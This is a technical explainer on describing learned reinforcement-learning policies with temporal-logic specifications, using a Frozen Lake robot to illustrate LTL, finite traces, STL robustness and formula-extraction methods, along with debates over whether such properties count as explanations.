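# Explaining learned policies with formal specifications: what extracted properties show and what they miss

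## Policies, traces and temporal-logic formulas

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what an agent observes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting the agent act, giving it a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy to increase the rewards. The policy is now usually a neural network, and people cannot tell what it will do by looking at the network. One response is to describe its behaviour in a formal logic, with statements such as "it always avoids the holes and eventually reaches the goal". Such a statement is called a specification. It has an exact meaning, so a computer can check it against any recorded run, and it is often short enough for a person to understand.

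Computer scientists developed these logics to state what programs and circuits must do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) surveys how roboticists have since used them to guide the training of policies and to check the trained policies. Explaining a policy is a further use, and it requires knowing what a formula describes and how to determine whether it is true.

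### A robot on a frozen lake

The running example is a small practice problem, Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* (Gymnasium is a software library of such problems). A robot has to cross a four-by-four grid of ice from the start S to the goal G without falling into a hole H:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The cells are numbered 0 to 15, row by row, with the start at 0, the goal at 15 and holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The robot can try to move left, down, right or up. The ice is slippery by default, so the robot moves in the intended direction or in either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A run ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including falling into a hole, earns 0.

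Such a problem can be modelled as a Markov decision process. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a version with seven parts: a finite set of states (here the cells), a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, a maximum number of steps, a distribution over starting states, and a labelling function, discussed below. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

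A robot's policy moves it down from cells 0, 4 and 9 and right from cells 8, 13 and 14. If the ice is not slippery, the robot visits cells 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15 in that order every time. On slippery ice, it follows that exact route only if six moves in a row go as intended, which has a probability of 1 in 729. At cell 8, where the policy moves right, the robot has a one in three chance of sliding down into the hole at 12. The policy is the same in both cases, but the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment acting on each other, is different. A trace is the record of one run of the closed loop, and temporal-logic formulas are true or false of traces.

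### Propositions and temporal operators

An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no statement about a state. The labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state. Two propositions are enough for the lake: "goal", which is true only in cell 15, and "hole", which is true in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. As Bacchiani points out, a formula can refer to the environment only through these labels. With these two propositions, no formula can distinguish a robot that keeps to the edge of the lake from one that goes between the holes, if both runs take the same number of steps.

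Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds four operators for time:

- X p ("next"): p is true at the next position of the trace.
- F p ("eventually", or "finally"): p is true now or at some later position.
- G p ("always", or "globally"): p is true now and at every later position.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position before that one.

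A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Here are two runs of the policy above, the second with a slip at cell 8:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, cell | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Run A, true propositions | none | none | none | none | none | none | goal |
| Run B, cell | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | | | |
| Run B, true propositions | none | none | none | hole | | | |

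Run A satisfies the formula "F goal and G not hole". The proposition "hole" is false at all seven positions, so "G not hole" is true. "F goal" requires "goal" to be true at only one position, and it is true at position 6. Run B does not satisfy the formula. In that run, "hole" is false at positions 0, 1 and 2 but true at position 3, and one such position is enough to make "G not hole" false. "F goal" is also false, because the run ends without "goal" ever being true.

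A robot can also satisfy "G not hole" while violating "F goal", for example by shuttling between cells 0 and 4 until the time limit. The reverse cannot happen on this lake because a fall ends the run, so any robot that reaches the goal has stayed out of the holes. "G not hole" therefore adds nothing once "F goal" is true, though the formula alone doesn't show this.

### When the trace ends

LTL was originally a logic of infinite traces, suited to programs meant to run forever. Training runs end, so their traces are finite, and this difference matters more than one might expect. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, examines the consequences.

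In their version, X p ("next p") requires that a next position exists, so X p is false at the last position whatever p is. At that position, "not X goal" is true and "X not goal" is false, although the two are equivalent on infinite traces.

Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, "G F charger" means that a robot returns to its charger infinitely often, while "F G charger" means that it eventually stays there forever. On a finite trace, both mean that the robot is at the charger at the last position. Formulas with a connective between the operators keep more of their meaning. For example, "G (request implies F grant)" still means that a grant follows or coincides with each request.

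On a finite trace, "F goal" still means that the robot eventually reaches the goal, but it is easier to refute. No finite part of an infinite run can show that the robot will never reach the goal. On a finite trace, the formula is false if the run stops before the robot gets there. It is false even if the robot was in cell 14, one move short, when the 100 steps ran out, so the result depends partly on the time limit.

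### A formula as a state machine

Computers usually check a formula by turning it into a state machine. Every LTL formula over finite traces has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) credits to De Giacomo and Vardi. The automaton for "F goal and G not hole" needs three states, labelled here "searching", "arrived" and "failed". It starts in "searching" and reads the trace one position at a time. If "hole" is true, it moves to "failed", a trap state that it can never leave. If "goal" is true and "hole" is not, it moves from "searching" to "arrived". Otherwise it stays where it is. It accepts the trace if it is in "arrived" when the trace ends. On run A it stays in "searching" for six positions and moves to "arrived" at the last, and on run B it moves to "failed" at the fourth. The current state thus summarizes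 how much of the task is left. Other formulas can need far more states. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), the size of the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

### Real-valued signals and margins

Many controllers work with quantities such as distances, speeds and voltages, which yes-or-no labels describe only crudely. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such cases in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time bounds. In an example from a later article by Maler and Ničković, the absolute value of a signal x must stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

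Suppose the robot now moves freely across the ice, and sensors record its distance h to the nearest hole and its distance g to the goal, in metres, once a second. An STL counterpart of the grid formula is

F[0,4] (g ≤ 0.5) and G[0,4] (h ≥ 0.3),

or in words: at some time in the first four seconds the robot comes within half a metre of the goal, and throughout those seconds it keeps at least 30 centimetres from every hole.

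An STL formula is true or false of a signal, but it also has a robustness, the signed margin by which the signal satisfies it. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) sets out the rules for sampled signals. The robustness of a comparison is the distance from the threshold, positive on the permitted side. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest over its time window. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest in the same way. "Until" combines them: for each moment at which q might come true, take the smaller of q's margin then and p's worst margin before then, and keep the best result. For a signal with five points:

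| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| h − 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| g | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 − g | −2.5 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The "always" part has robustness 0.1, the smallest entry in its row, which occurs when the robot passes closest to a hole. The "eventually" part has robustness 0.2, the largest entry in its row. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the signal satisfies it. If the deadline for reaching the goal were three seconds, the robustness of the "eventually" part would fall to −0.3. The whole formula would then also have robustness −0.3, and the signal would violate it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) includes a theorem that positive robustness always means the formula is satisfied and negative robustness always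 means it is violated. A formula with robustness of exactly zero may be either satisfied or violated.

The size of the robustness value also matters. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) work with metric temporal logic, the timed logic that STL extends. They compare two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One signal barely satisfies it, and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail. They proved that if a signal satisfies a formula, any other signal that always stays within a distance smaller than the first signal's robustness also satisfies it. In the example above, the verdict would stay the same if every reading were off by less than 10 centimetres.

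That guarantee covers only the five recorded moments. Between seconds 2 and 3, the robot might have drifted to within 20 centimetres of a hole with no reading to show it. Fainekos and Pappas extend the guarantee to the time between samples by adding assumptions about how far the signal can move in that time.

### Three uses of the same formula

Nothing in "F goal and G not hole" shows what it is for, and people use such formulas for three quite different purposes.

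A temporal-logic formula may be a requirement, written in advance, that any acceptable policy must meet. Engineers then test the policy against it. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which tries to prove that every possible run satisfies the formula, from falsification, which searches for a run that violates it. If falsification finds no violating run, one may still exist.

It may be a training objective. Here the formula helps to produce the policy, for instance by paying out a reward when its automaton accepts the run, or by paying smaller rewards for progress towards acceptance. (Bacchiani also describes logical monitors that block unsafe actions without touching the reward.)

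A formula may also be an extracted property, inferred from a policy that already exists. In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023) search for the formula that best explains a trained policy, considering only formulas that join one "eventually" clause to one "always" clause. Their method also uses these formulas as training objectives, since it tests each candidate explanation by training a new policy on it and comparing that policy with the original.

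Run B, the slide into the hole, means something different in each case. If the formula is a requirement, the policy has failed it. If it was the training objective, either training was inadequate or the ice makes it impossible to satisfy the formula every time. If it is an extracted property, the description is wrong, and the policy may still be what its owner wanted. An extracted property can also be true even if nobody asked for it. The standard Frozen Lake reward has no penalty for holes, but training on it still discourages falling in because a fall ends the run before the robot can collect any reward.

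### Why the weights are not enough

A policy for the lake fits in a table of sixteen entries that anyone can read, but a neural policy is much harder to read. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes the policy for one Atari game as, to its user, a list of about fourteen thousand numbers. The network multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds the results over several layers, with a nonlinear step between layers. What any one weight contributes therefore depends on the other weights and the current input, and in general no single weight stands for "hole".

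Researchers can recover some of the structure with effort. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers found that the network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 internal channels, where a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in a certain direction. Erasing the memory of those channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. This is probably about as good as such work gets for a network that complex, and 21 channels still have no label.

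In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small policy network's weights alone which game the network had learned. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that the prompt in that experiment labelled each input channel. Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 without such labels on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but relied on datasets it knew to interpret them, and mistook a 99.57%-accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos. Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs, and they concern classifiers rather than policies. *Same Fix, Different Weights* is more encouraging about policies, because it found that Claude could work out which inputs a policy depends on and could recognise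 known controllers. This still falls well short of knowing what the policy will do from every state.

Even a perfect understanding of a policy's weights would not be enough to tell which formulas its runs satisfy, because the runs also depend on the environment. The example policy has the same sixteen entries on dry ice and on slippery ice, but "G not hole" is true of all its runs on dry ice and false of many on slippery ice.

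## The argument for explaining a policy by its logical properties

The case for offering formulas such as "F goal and G not hole" as explanations of a policy has four steps:

1. A temporal-logic formula has one exact meaning.
2. A computer can check whether a given policy satisfies it.
3. The formula is short, and it uses words that its readers know.
4. Someone who reads it can therefore predict what the policy will do, or judge whether that is acceptable.

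Step 4 is a claim about how well people perform with a formula in front of them. It doesn't follow logically from the other steps, and only experiments can settle it. The argument also has an unstated fifth step, that whatever lets people predict or judge a policy counts as an explanation of it.

### Who has argued for it

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, chose linear temporal logic (LTL) mainly because they considered it easier to read than state machines. They wanted to learn models of behaviour from recorded traces, and state machines often have too many states and transitions for a person to understand. They call LTL's greater readability a premise of their paper and support it only modestly, by noting that non-experts widely use LTL to specify software and that formulas translate easily into English, as in "Always have-key".

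They also compared sizes. For formulas as small as "p U q", the equivalent state machines had only three or four states but 24 to 32 transitions. This comparison exaggerates LTL's size advantage, because the totals count a separate transition from each state for each of the eight combinations of truth values that three propositions can have. A machine with conditions on its transitions, like the lake automaton with its rule "if 'hole' is true, move to 'failed'", needs far fewer.

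Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, trained two robot arms to cook and serve hot dogs. Before training, they wrote the task and the safety rules in a temporal logic and derived the reward from the formula's automaton. They claimed the language is close to plain English and the resulting reward is easy to interpret. A separate safety mechanism corrected the learned policy's unsafe actions, and they did not verify the policy itself. Their work is therefore evidence about requirements and training objectives, and only indirectly about extracted properties. They also say that people commonly verify trained policies to interpret them, and they describe the goal as understanding "how and why" a policy makes its decisions. That description is too strong, because a successful check shows only that the policy's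 behaviour satisfies the formula.

*Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*, by DeCastro, Leung and colleagues, comes closest to interpreting an existing policy. Their policy imitates human drivers, and two adjustable numbers with no obvious meaning set its driving style. The researchers wrote STL templates with blank thresholds for "severe" and "benign" encounters with the car behind, and fitted the thresholds to data. They then reworked the two numbers so that changing one moves the driving from benign to severe. They assume, but did not test, that people can interpret the templates.

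Their own results give some reason for doubt. The "severe" template is meant to pick out collisions and near-collisions, and one of its clauses requires the gap between the cars to fall to or below a threshold, which was fitted at 91.36. If the unit is the metre, that clause is true of most cars that anyone would say are following each other, so the template is easy to read but the fitted formula doesn't mean what a reader would expect.

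### What each step requires

The operators of temporal logic have exact definitions, but a formula is only as exact as its propositions. On the lake, the cell number determines whether "hole" is true. In the hot-dog experiment, a camera running image-recognition software detected whether a hot dog was ready to serve, so "Do not serve until a hot dog is ready" meant "Do not serve until the software reports that a hot dog is ready". Showing that a formula means exactly what readers take it to mean requires showing that each detector matches the ordinary meaning of its word.

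Checking a formula on all possible runs is much harder than checking it on one recorded run. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues that the computation needed to verify a neural network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. The study timed the verification of 500 random queries per environment, each testing whether any state within given bounds leads the policy to an action within given bounds. These queries concern single decisions, so even a complete set of answers would leave out how the environment responds. The study also describes designing queries that cover all risks as an open problem. The second step therefore holds only if someone has thought of the right formula and the check covers the closed loop of policy and environment, using either an accurate model of the environment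 or enough sampled runs to support a stated level of confidence.

How short a formula is depends partly on what one counts. Li and colleagues can state their cooking task in a sentence: turn on the grill, place the sausage on it, go to the home position, wait five minutes, and so on. The automaton for that task has 22 nodes and 43 edges. The sentence is short because it uses names for longer formulas. "Grasped", for example, requires the arm to reach the object with its gripper open, to close the gripper eventually, and not to close it before arriving. A fair test of the third step would count these definitions and use formulas extracted from realistic policies instead of textbook examples. DeCastro and colleagues list finding formulas that are both expressive enough and readable as one of the problems still to be solved.

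The formula "G not hole" may be all that the robot's owner needs to judge the robot acceptable, but a reader needs a much more detailed description to predict its next move. The fourth step therefore has to be shown separately for judging and for predicting, by comparing people who have the formula with people who have, say, only recordings of some runs.

### Questions that a property can answer

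Properties are best suited to questions about what a policy does, such as eventually reaching the goal ("F goal"), and what it never does, such as entering a hole ("G not hole"). A related question is which starting states are dangerous. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022) presents an algorithm that takes a policy and a set of labelled states and returns formulas that are consistent with the policy and separate the positive states from the negative ones. The paper describes this as extracting human-interpretable properties from an uninterpretable policy, and suggests that an expert could use them to tune the policy.

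Formulas can also show how two policies differ. Kim et al. (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, looked for formulas that describe the differences between two sets of traces, whereas earlier methods mostly looked for formulas satisfied by every trace in one set. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, did something similar with policies for an eight-by-eight frozen lake. They trained ten policies to reach a campsite while always avoiding the holes, and ten others only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, their program found a formula that separates the two groups: the probability of never entering a hole ("G not hole") is above 0.76 for every policy in the first group and for none in the second.

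A formula of this kind doesn't necessarily describe the policy, though it is easy to read as if it did. The one that Roy and colleagues found doesn't mention the campsite, although all twenty policies were trained to go there. Camacho and McIlraith noticed the same thing when they learned formulas to recognise four ways of shipping a set of five orders, each in its own fixed sequence. One formula identified its target perfectly just by requiring that order 5 stay unshipped until a certain number of stacks was available. They point out that such formulas are simpler than a description of the target behaviour and happen to be enough to tell it from the alternatives.

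### Two networks with the same behaviour

Suppose two networks can each control the robot on dry ice, and each receives the robot's cell number and a picture of the lake. Network A ignores the picture and has memorised one action for each cell. Network B finds the holes in the picture and works out a route around them. On the standard map they choose the same action in every cell, so they produce the same traces with the same probabilities. No temporal-logic formula about those traces can be true of one network and false of the other, so the formulas don't show how each network computes its actions.

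If a new hole is added at cell 8, network A still moves down from cell 4 and falls in, while network B goes around through cells 1, 2, 6, 10 and 14. The difference in how the networks work didn't show on the standard map, but it now determines whether the robot reaches the goal. A formula can capture this difference only if someone checks it on many maps. "G not hole" would be true of network B on every map that has a safe route, but false of network A on some of them.

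If the networks chose the same action for every possible input, they would behave the same on any map. Their inner workings might still differ, for instance if one looked up stored answers and the other searched for a route each time. That difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to retrain or modify one of them, but an operator who left them unchanged would never notice it. How much a property misses by ignoring the computation therefore depends on the range of situations the check covered.

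The formulas also don't show why training produced the behaviour. Two identical policies satisfy the same formulas, even if one learned to avoid holes from an explicit penalty and the other from the standard reward, which contains no penalty. Bacchiani points out that this limit applies even to formulas used in training, since a policy can satisfy a clause that had no influence on what it learned.

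Other methods address these questions directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes techniques that alter parts of an observation and record how the policy's choices change. Applied to the two networks, such a technique would show that only network B depends on the picture. For the training question, the survey describes influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one training example were removed or given more weight. It also reports that influence functions have performed poorly on large language models, so they may not answer the training question well either.

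*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It divides explanations of whole policies into readable policies, summaries of a policy, readable models of the environment and visual analysis. An extracted property is closest to a summary, because it concerns the whole policy and is produced after training.

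### Is a description an explanation?

Even if all four steps were true, one could object that extracted properties describe a policy but don't explain it, however exact and readable they are. On this view, "G not hole" (the robot always avoids the holes) doesn't explain why the robot turned right at cell 8. The formula is true because the robot makes that turn, and others like it, in run after run. It summarizes the turns, so it cannot also produce them.

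Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar complaint about the related practice of building a second, simpler model to imitate an unreadable one. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the original never uses race. Rudin proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

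Temporal formulas carry the same risk, especially when they contain "implies", which in logic rules out certain combinations of events but does not express causation. Suppose "G (pedestrian implies F brake)" is true of a self-driving car in every test. A reader will probably conclude that the car brakes because it has seen a pedestrian. But if every pedestrian in the tests was on a marked crossing, the network might be responding only to the stripes.

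Some researchers already use the more modest word "description". Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, calls learned temporal formulas "(partial) descriptions of an agent's policy". Using it everywhere would remove part of the objection with little drawback, though there are also more substantial replies.

The most practical argument for explaining a policy by its logical properties is that people who ask for an explanation often want to know about behaviour. An official deciding whether delivery robots may use the pavement needs to know whether they stop for pedestrians and stay out of the road. Given a complete account of the network's internal channels, the official would still have to work out what the robots do. This argument is convincing for conditions like those in which the properties were checked. For a kind of pavement that nobody tested, some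 of the best evidence of how the robots will behave is whether the network responds to people or to painted stripes, and the formula doesn't provide that.

A verified property also applies to runs that haven't happened yet. If someone has proved "G not hole" for every run from every starting cell, we know the robot would not have fallen in if it had started from cell 10. Trends in recorded predictions cannot establish this. A property inferred only from recorded runs lacks much of this advantage, since the next run may violate it.

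A formula that served as the training objective can also help explain a policy. Li and colleagues noticed that their robot arm was slow to learn to turn on the grill, and they traced this to the reward derived from their formula, which gave no credit until the arm flipped the switch. They could use the formula to explain the slow learning because it had shaped the training. An extracted property did not shape the training, and it can be true of a policy that was trained for something else entirely.

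These replies justify giving a policy's properties to people who have to decide whether to accept or use it, but they don't show that a property explains why the policy took a particular action, as in "it turned because it always avoids holes".

### Should the policy have been readable from the start?

Rudin's main objection is to explaining black boxes at all. For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, Rudin argues, developers should instead use a model restricted to a form that people can read, such as a short list of rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

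Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results improved performance by more than that, because it revealed mistakes in the data. Adding an explanation to a black box also gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

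Rudin further argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, one could discard the original and use the explanation. This is a strong argument against a surrogate, which gives an action for every state and so can give the wrong one. It doesn't apply to a single property. "G not hole" can be true of every run, but it can't replace the policy, because it leaves most of the robot's choices open. A formula that leaves so much open is vulnerable to another of Rudin's criticisms, that explanations often omit too much. Rudin's example is a pair of heat maps that mark which parts of an image a classifier uses. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical. Similarly, "F goal" is true both of good policies and of reckless ones that happen to reach the goal.

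The usual reply to the main objection is that a readable controller may perform worse, or that nobody may know how to build one. Rudin's evidence comes largely from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, but many controllers work from camera images. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a way to learn policies written as short programs, but tested it only on symbolic inputs and left perception to future work. *Interpretable Machine Learning* itself acknowledged in 2021 that no general, well-performing method for interpretable deep reinforcement learning was known.

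Still, the reply is weaker for some problems than for others. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves that mazes always have an optimal policy that is a readable decision tree. Rudin is therefore right about a robot crossing a grid of ice, and there is little reason to use a neural network for it. Saulières lists 54 papers on policies that are readable by design, compared with 34 on readable imitations of opaque ones, so researchers have not neglected the option.

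The disagreement is about tasks for which nobody has found a good readable controller. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so Rudin's rule would forbid a neural controller in any high-stakes use of this kind. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that black boxes would rarely, if ever, be allowed there. Someone who thinks the benefits of a self-driving car or a surgical robot could justify an opaque controller will reject the rule and want the best available partial descriptions of the controller.

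Properties would still be needed even if the controller were readable. In the lake policy's table, the entry for cell 4 is "down". On slippery ice, a robot that tries to move down from cell 4 is equally likely to reach cell 8, slide right, into the hole at cell 5, or bump into the left edge and stay where it is. If it stays, it tries again with the same odds, so it is as likely to end up in the hole as to reach cell 8. A person could read the whole table without noticing this, because the entry looks harmless. Someone still has to check "G not hole" against the policy and the ice together, and a small table makes that check much easier than a neural network does.

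## Inferring formulas from a policy's behaviour

Extraction methods search for a formula that fits examples of behaviour, so that a person doesn't have to think of one to check, such as "F goal and G not hole". In the usual set-up, a person records some runs and sorts them into accepted and rejected ones, and a program looks for a formula that is true of every accepted run and false of every rejected one. Researchers call such a formula consistent with the examples. A person also has to choose the atomic propositions.

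### Templates with blanks

The simplest method fixes the shape of the formula in advance and leaves some numbers blank. For example, the template "G[0,4] (h ≥ c)" means that the robot stays at least c metres from every hole for four seconds. The smallest value of h in the five-point signal used earlier was 0.4, so the template is true of that signal for every c up to 0.4. The most informative choice is 0.4, because all the lower values follow from it. With more runs, the program would use the smallest distance in any of them.

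A template with two blanks may have no single best choice of values. The template "F[0,b] (g ≤ r)" means that the robot comes within r metres of the goal in the first b seconds. In the same signal, the robot was 0.8 metres from the goal at second 3 and 0.3 metres at second 4. So "within 0.8 metres in 3 seconds" and "within 0.3 metres in 4 seconds" are both true, and neither implies the other. Somebody has to decide whether readers would rather know how quickly the robot approached or how close it got.

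A template can't reveal a kind of behaviour that its author didn't anticipate. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, point out that earlier methods for learning temporal formulas either relied on templates or allowed only very restricted kinds of formula. Their own program searches all of linear temporal logic (LTL).

### Finding the shortest formula by hand

Many formulas usually fit the same examples. Neider and Gavran look for the shortest, because they expect short formulas to be easier for people to understand. Here are five runs of the example policy on slippery ice, including runs A and B from earlier. Someone has rejected the two that ended in a hole.

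| Run | Cells visited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14, 15 | accepted |
| C | 0, 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14, 15 | accepted |
| D | 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 9, 13, 14, 15 | accepted |
| B | 0, 4, 8, 12 | rejected |
| E | 0, 4, 5 | rejected |

The propositions are still "goal" and "hole". The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas in it, counting the formula itself, so "goal" has size 1 and "F goal" has size 2. "G not hole" has size 3 because it contains "hole", "not hole" and "G not hole".

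The search starts at size 1, with "goal" and "hole". Both are false at position 0 of every run, since the robot always starts in cell 0, so neither separates the accepted runs from the rejected ones. At size 2 there are eight formulas, leaving aside pointless ones such as "goal or goal":

| Formulas of size 2 | Accepted runs | Rejected runs |
|---|---|---|
| not goal, not hole | true | true |
| X goal, X hole, G goal, G hole | false | false |
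| F hole | false | true |
| F goal | true | false |

"F goal" is the shortest consistent formula. It doesn't mention holes, although runs B and E were rejected for falling into them. "G not hole" is also consistent, but it is one symbol longer. Some later programs count "not hole" as a single symbol, which makes the two formulas equally short. The way a program counts symbols can therefore determine whether the explanation is about reaching the goal or avoiding the holes.

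The choice of examples matters even more. Suppose the person also accepts a run in which the robot keeps bumping into the left edge until its 100 steps are up. "F goal" is false of that run, so no formula of size 2 fits the examples any longer, and "G not hole" becomes one of the shortest formulas that fit. The extracted property therefore changes from a goal to a safety rule even though the policy is the same.

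### Automating the search

A program can do the same thing by enumeration, building longer formulas out of shorter ones and testing each against the examples. The number of formulas grows quickly with size. With three propositions and "not hole" counted as one symbol, there are 24 formulas of size 2 or less, 186 of size 3 or less and 7,314 of size 5 or less. Enumeration programs therefore skip redundant formulas such as "F F goal", which means the same as "F goal".

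Neider and Gavran instead translate the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem. A SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints, and existing solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. For a given size n, the program describes an unknown formula as n numbered parts, each of which may use the parts before it. The variables record three kinds of fact:

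- which proposition or operator each part carries;
- which earlier parts each operator applies to;
- whether each part is true at each position of each run.

The constraints assign exactly one symbol to each part of the formula and make the truth values follow the operators' definitions. The last part, which is the whole formula, must be true at position 0 of every accepted run and false at position 0 of every rejected run.

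With the five runs above, the problem for n = 1 has no solution. For n = 2, the solver can set part 1 to "goal" and part 2 to "F" applied to part 1. On run A, part 1 is false at the first six positions and true at the seventh, so part 2 is true at all seven. On run B, both parts are false everywhere. The program translates this solution into the formula "F goal". Since it tries values of n in increasing order from 1, the first formula it finds is as short as possible. A user can also ask for more formulas that fit, to check whether the examples support several explanations.

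Neider and Gavran tested this on 192 sets of between 50 and 5,000 random traces, labelled using common formula patterns. The program often ran out of time on sets of more than about 2,000 traces. A faster variant finds formulas for small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. At its default settings, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds each, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

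Enumeration is sometimes a better choice than SAT solving. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) found enumeration faster at every size they tested. For target formulas of size 7, enumeration took 8.8 seconds and the SAT approach took 22.4 seconds.

Both approaches have to fit every label, so a single mislabelled run can make the formula longer and stranger. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as possible instead of all of them. By design, the resulting formulas are never longer than those from Neider and Gavran's method.

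### Choosing examples that separate rival formulas

Both "F goal" and "G not hole" fit runs A to E, so those runs can't show which formula is intended. To resolve such ambiguities, Roy and Huang's program keeps a list of all the formulas that fit so far and constructs a trace that satisfies one but not another. It then asks a person, whom they call the teacher, to accept or reject the trace, and either answer eliminates at least one formula.

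In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the program's best guess only requires some later delivery after each pickup. The program therefore shows the teacher the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the teacher's rejection eliminates that guess. The program finds the right formula after 16 labels if the teacher also gives a hint in words, and after 20 without one. In tests on 36 target formulas, it found every one when it compared all the rivals. Beyond an initial ten traces, it needed on average 6.2 more labels when it could use any sequence of events as a query, and 2.5 when it could use only runs that were possible in a given environment.

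The teacher in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, but human teachers will sometimes make mistakes. The method recovers what the teacher wants, so its result is a requirement. For the method to extract a property of a trained policy, the teacher would instead have to answer whether the policy could ever produce a given trace.

The teacher's answers cannot distinguish every pair of formulas. Roy and Huang note that no example can separate two formulas that differ only on traces the environment makes impossible. On the lake, "F goal" and "F goal and G not hole" are such a pair, because a fall ends the run, so any run that reaches the goal has avoided the holes. A program that prefers short formulas will choose "F goal", which doesn't mention the holes.

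### Learning without rejected runs

A trained policy's runs include no examples of what it would never do, and collecting bad runs on purpose may be unacceptable if the policy drives a car. A search for a formula that is true of every recorded run can return two useless answers.

Every possible trace satisfies the formula "true", so the formula fits any set of accepted runs. It is also as short as a formula can be, but it contains no information about the policy.

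The other is a list of what happened in the recorded runs. In runs A, C and D, the robot reaches the goal at positions 6, 7 and 8. A formula can state exactly that by putting six, seven and eight X operators in front of "goal" in three separate clauses and joining the clauses with "or". A run that takes nine moves violates this formula, though nobody would think it was a different kind of behaviour. More clauses can also fix the length of the run and every other label, so that only the recorded sequences satisfy the formula. Rejected examples don't remove this problem. Neider and Gavran point out that a formula can always list the first difference between each accepted run and each rejected one, and they dismiss such formulas as overfitting.

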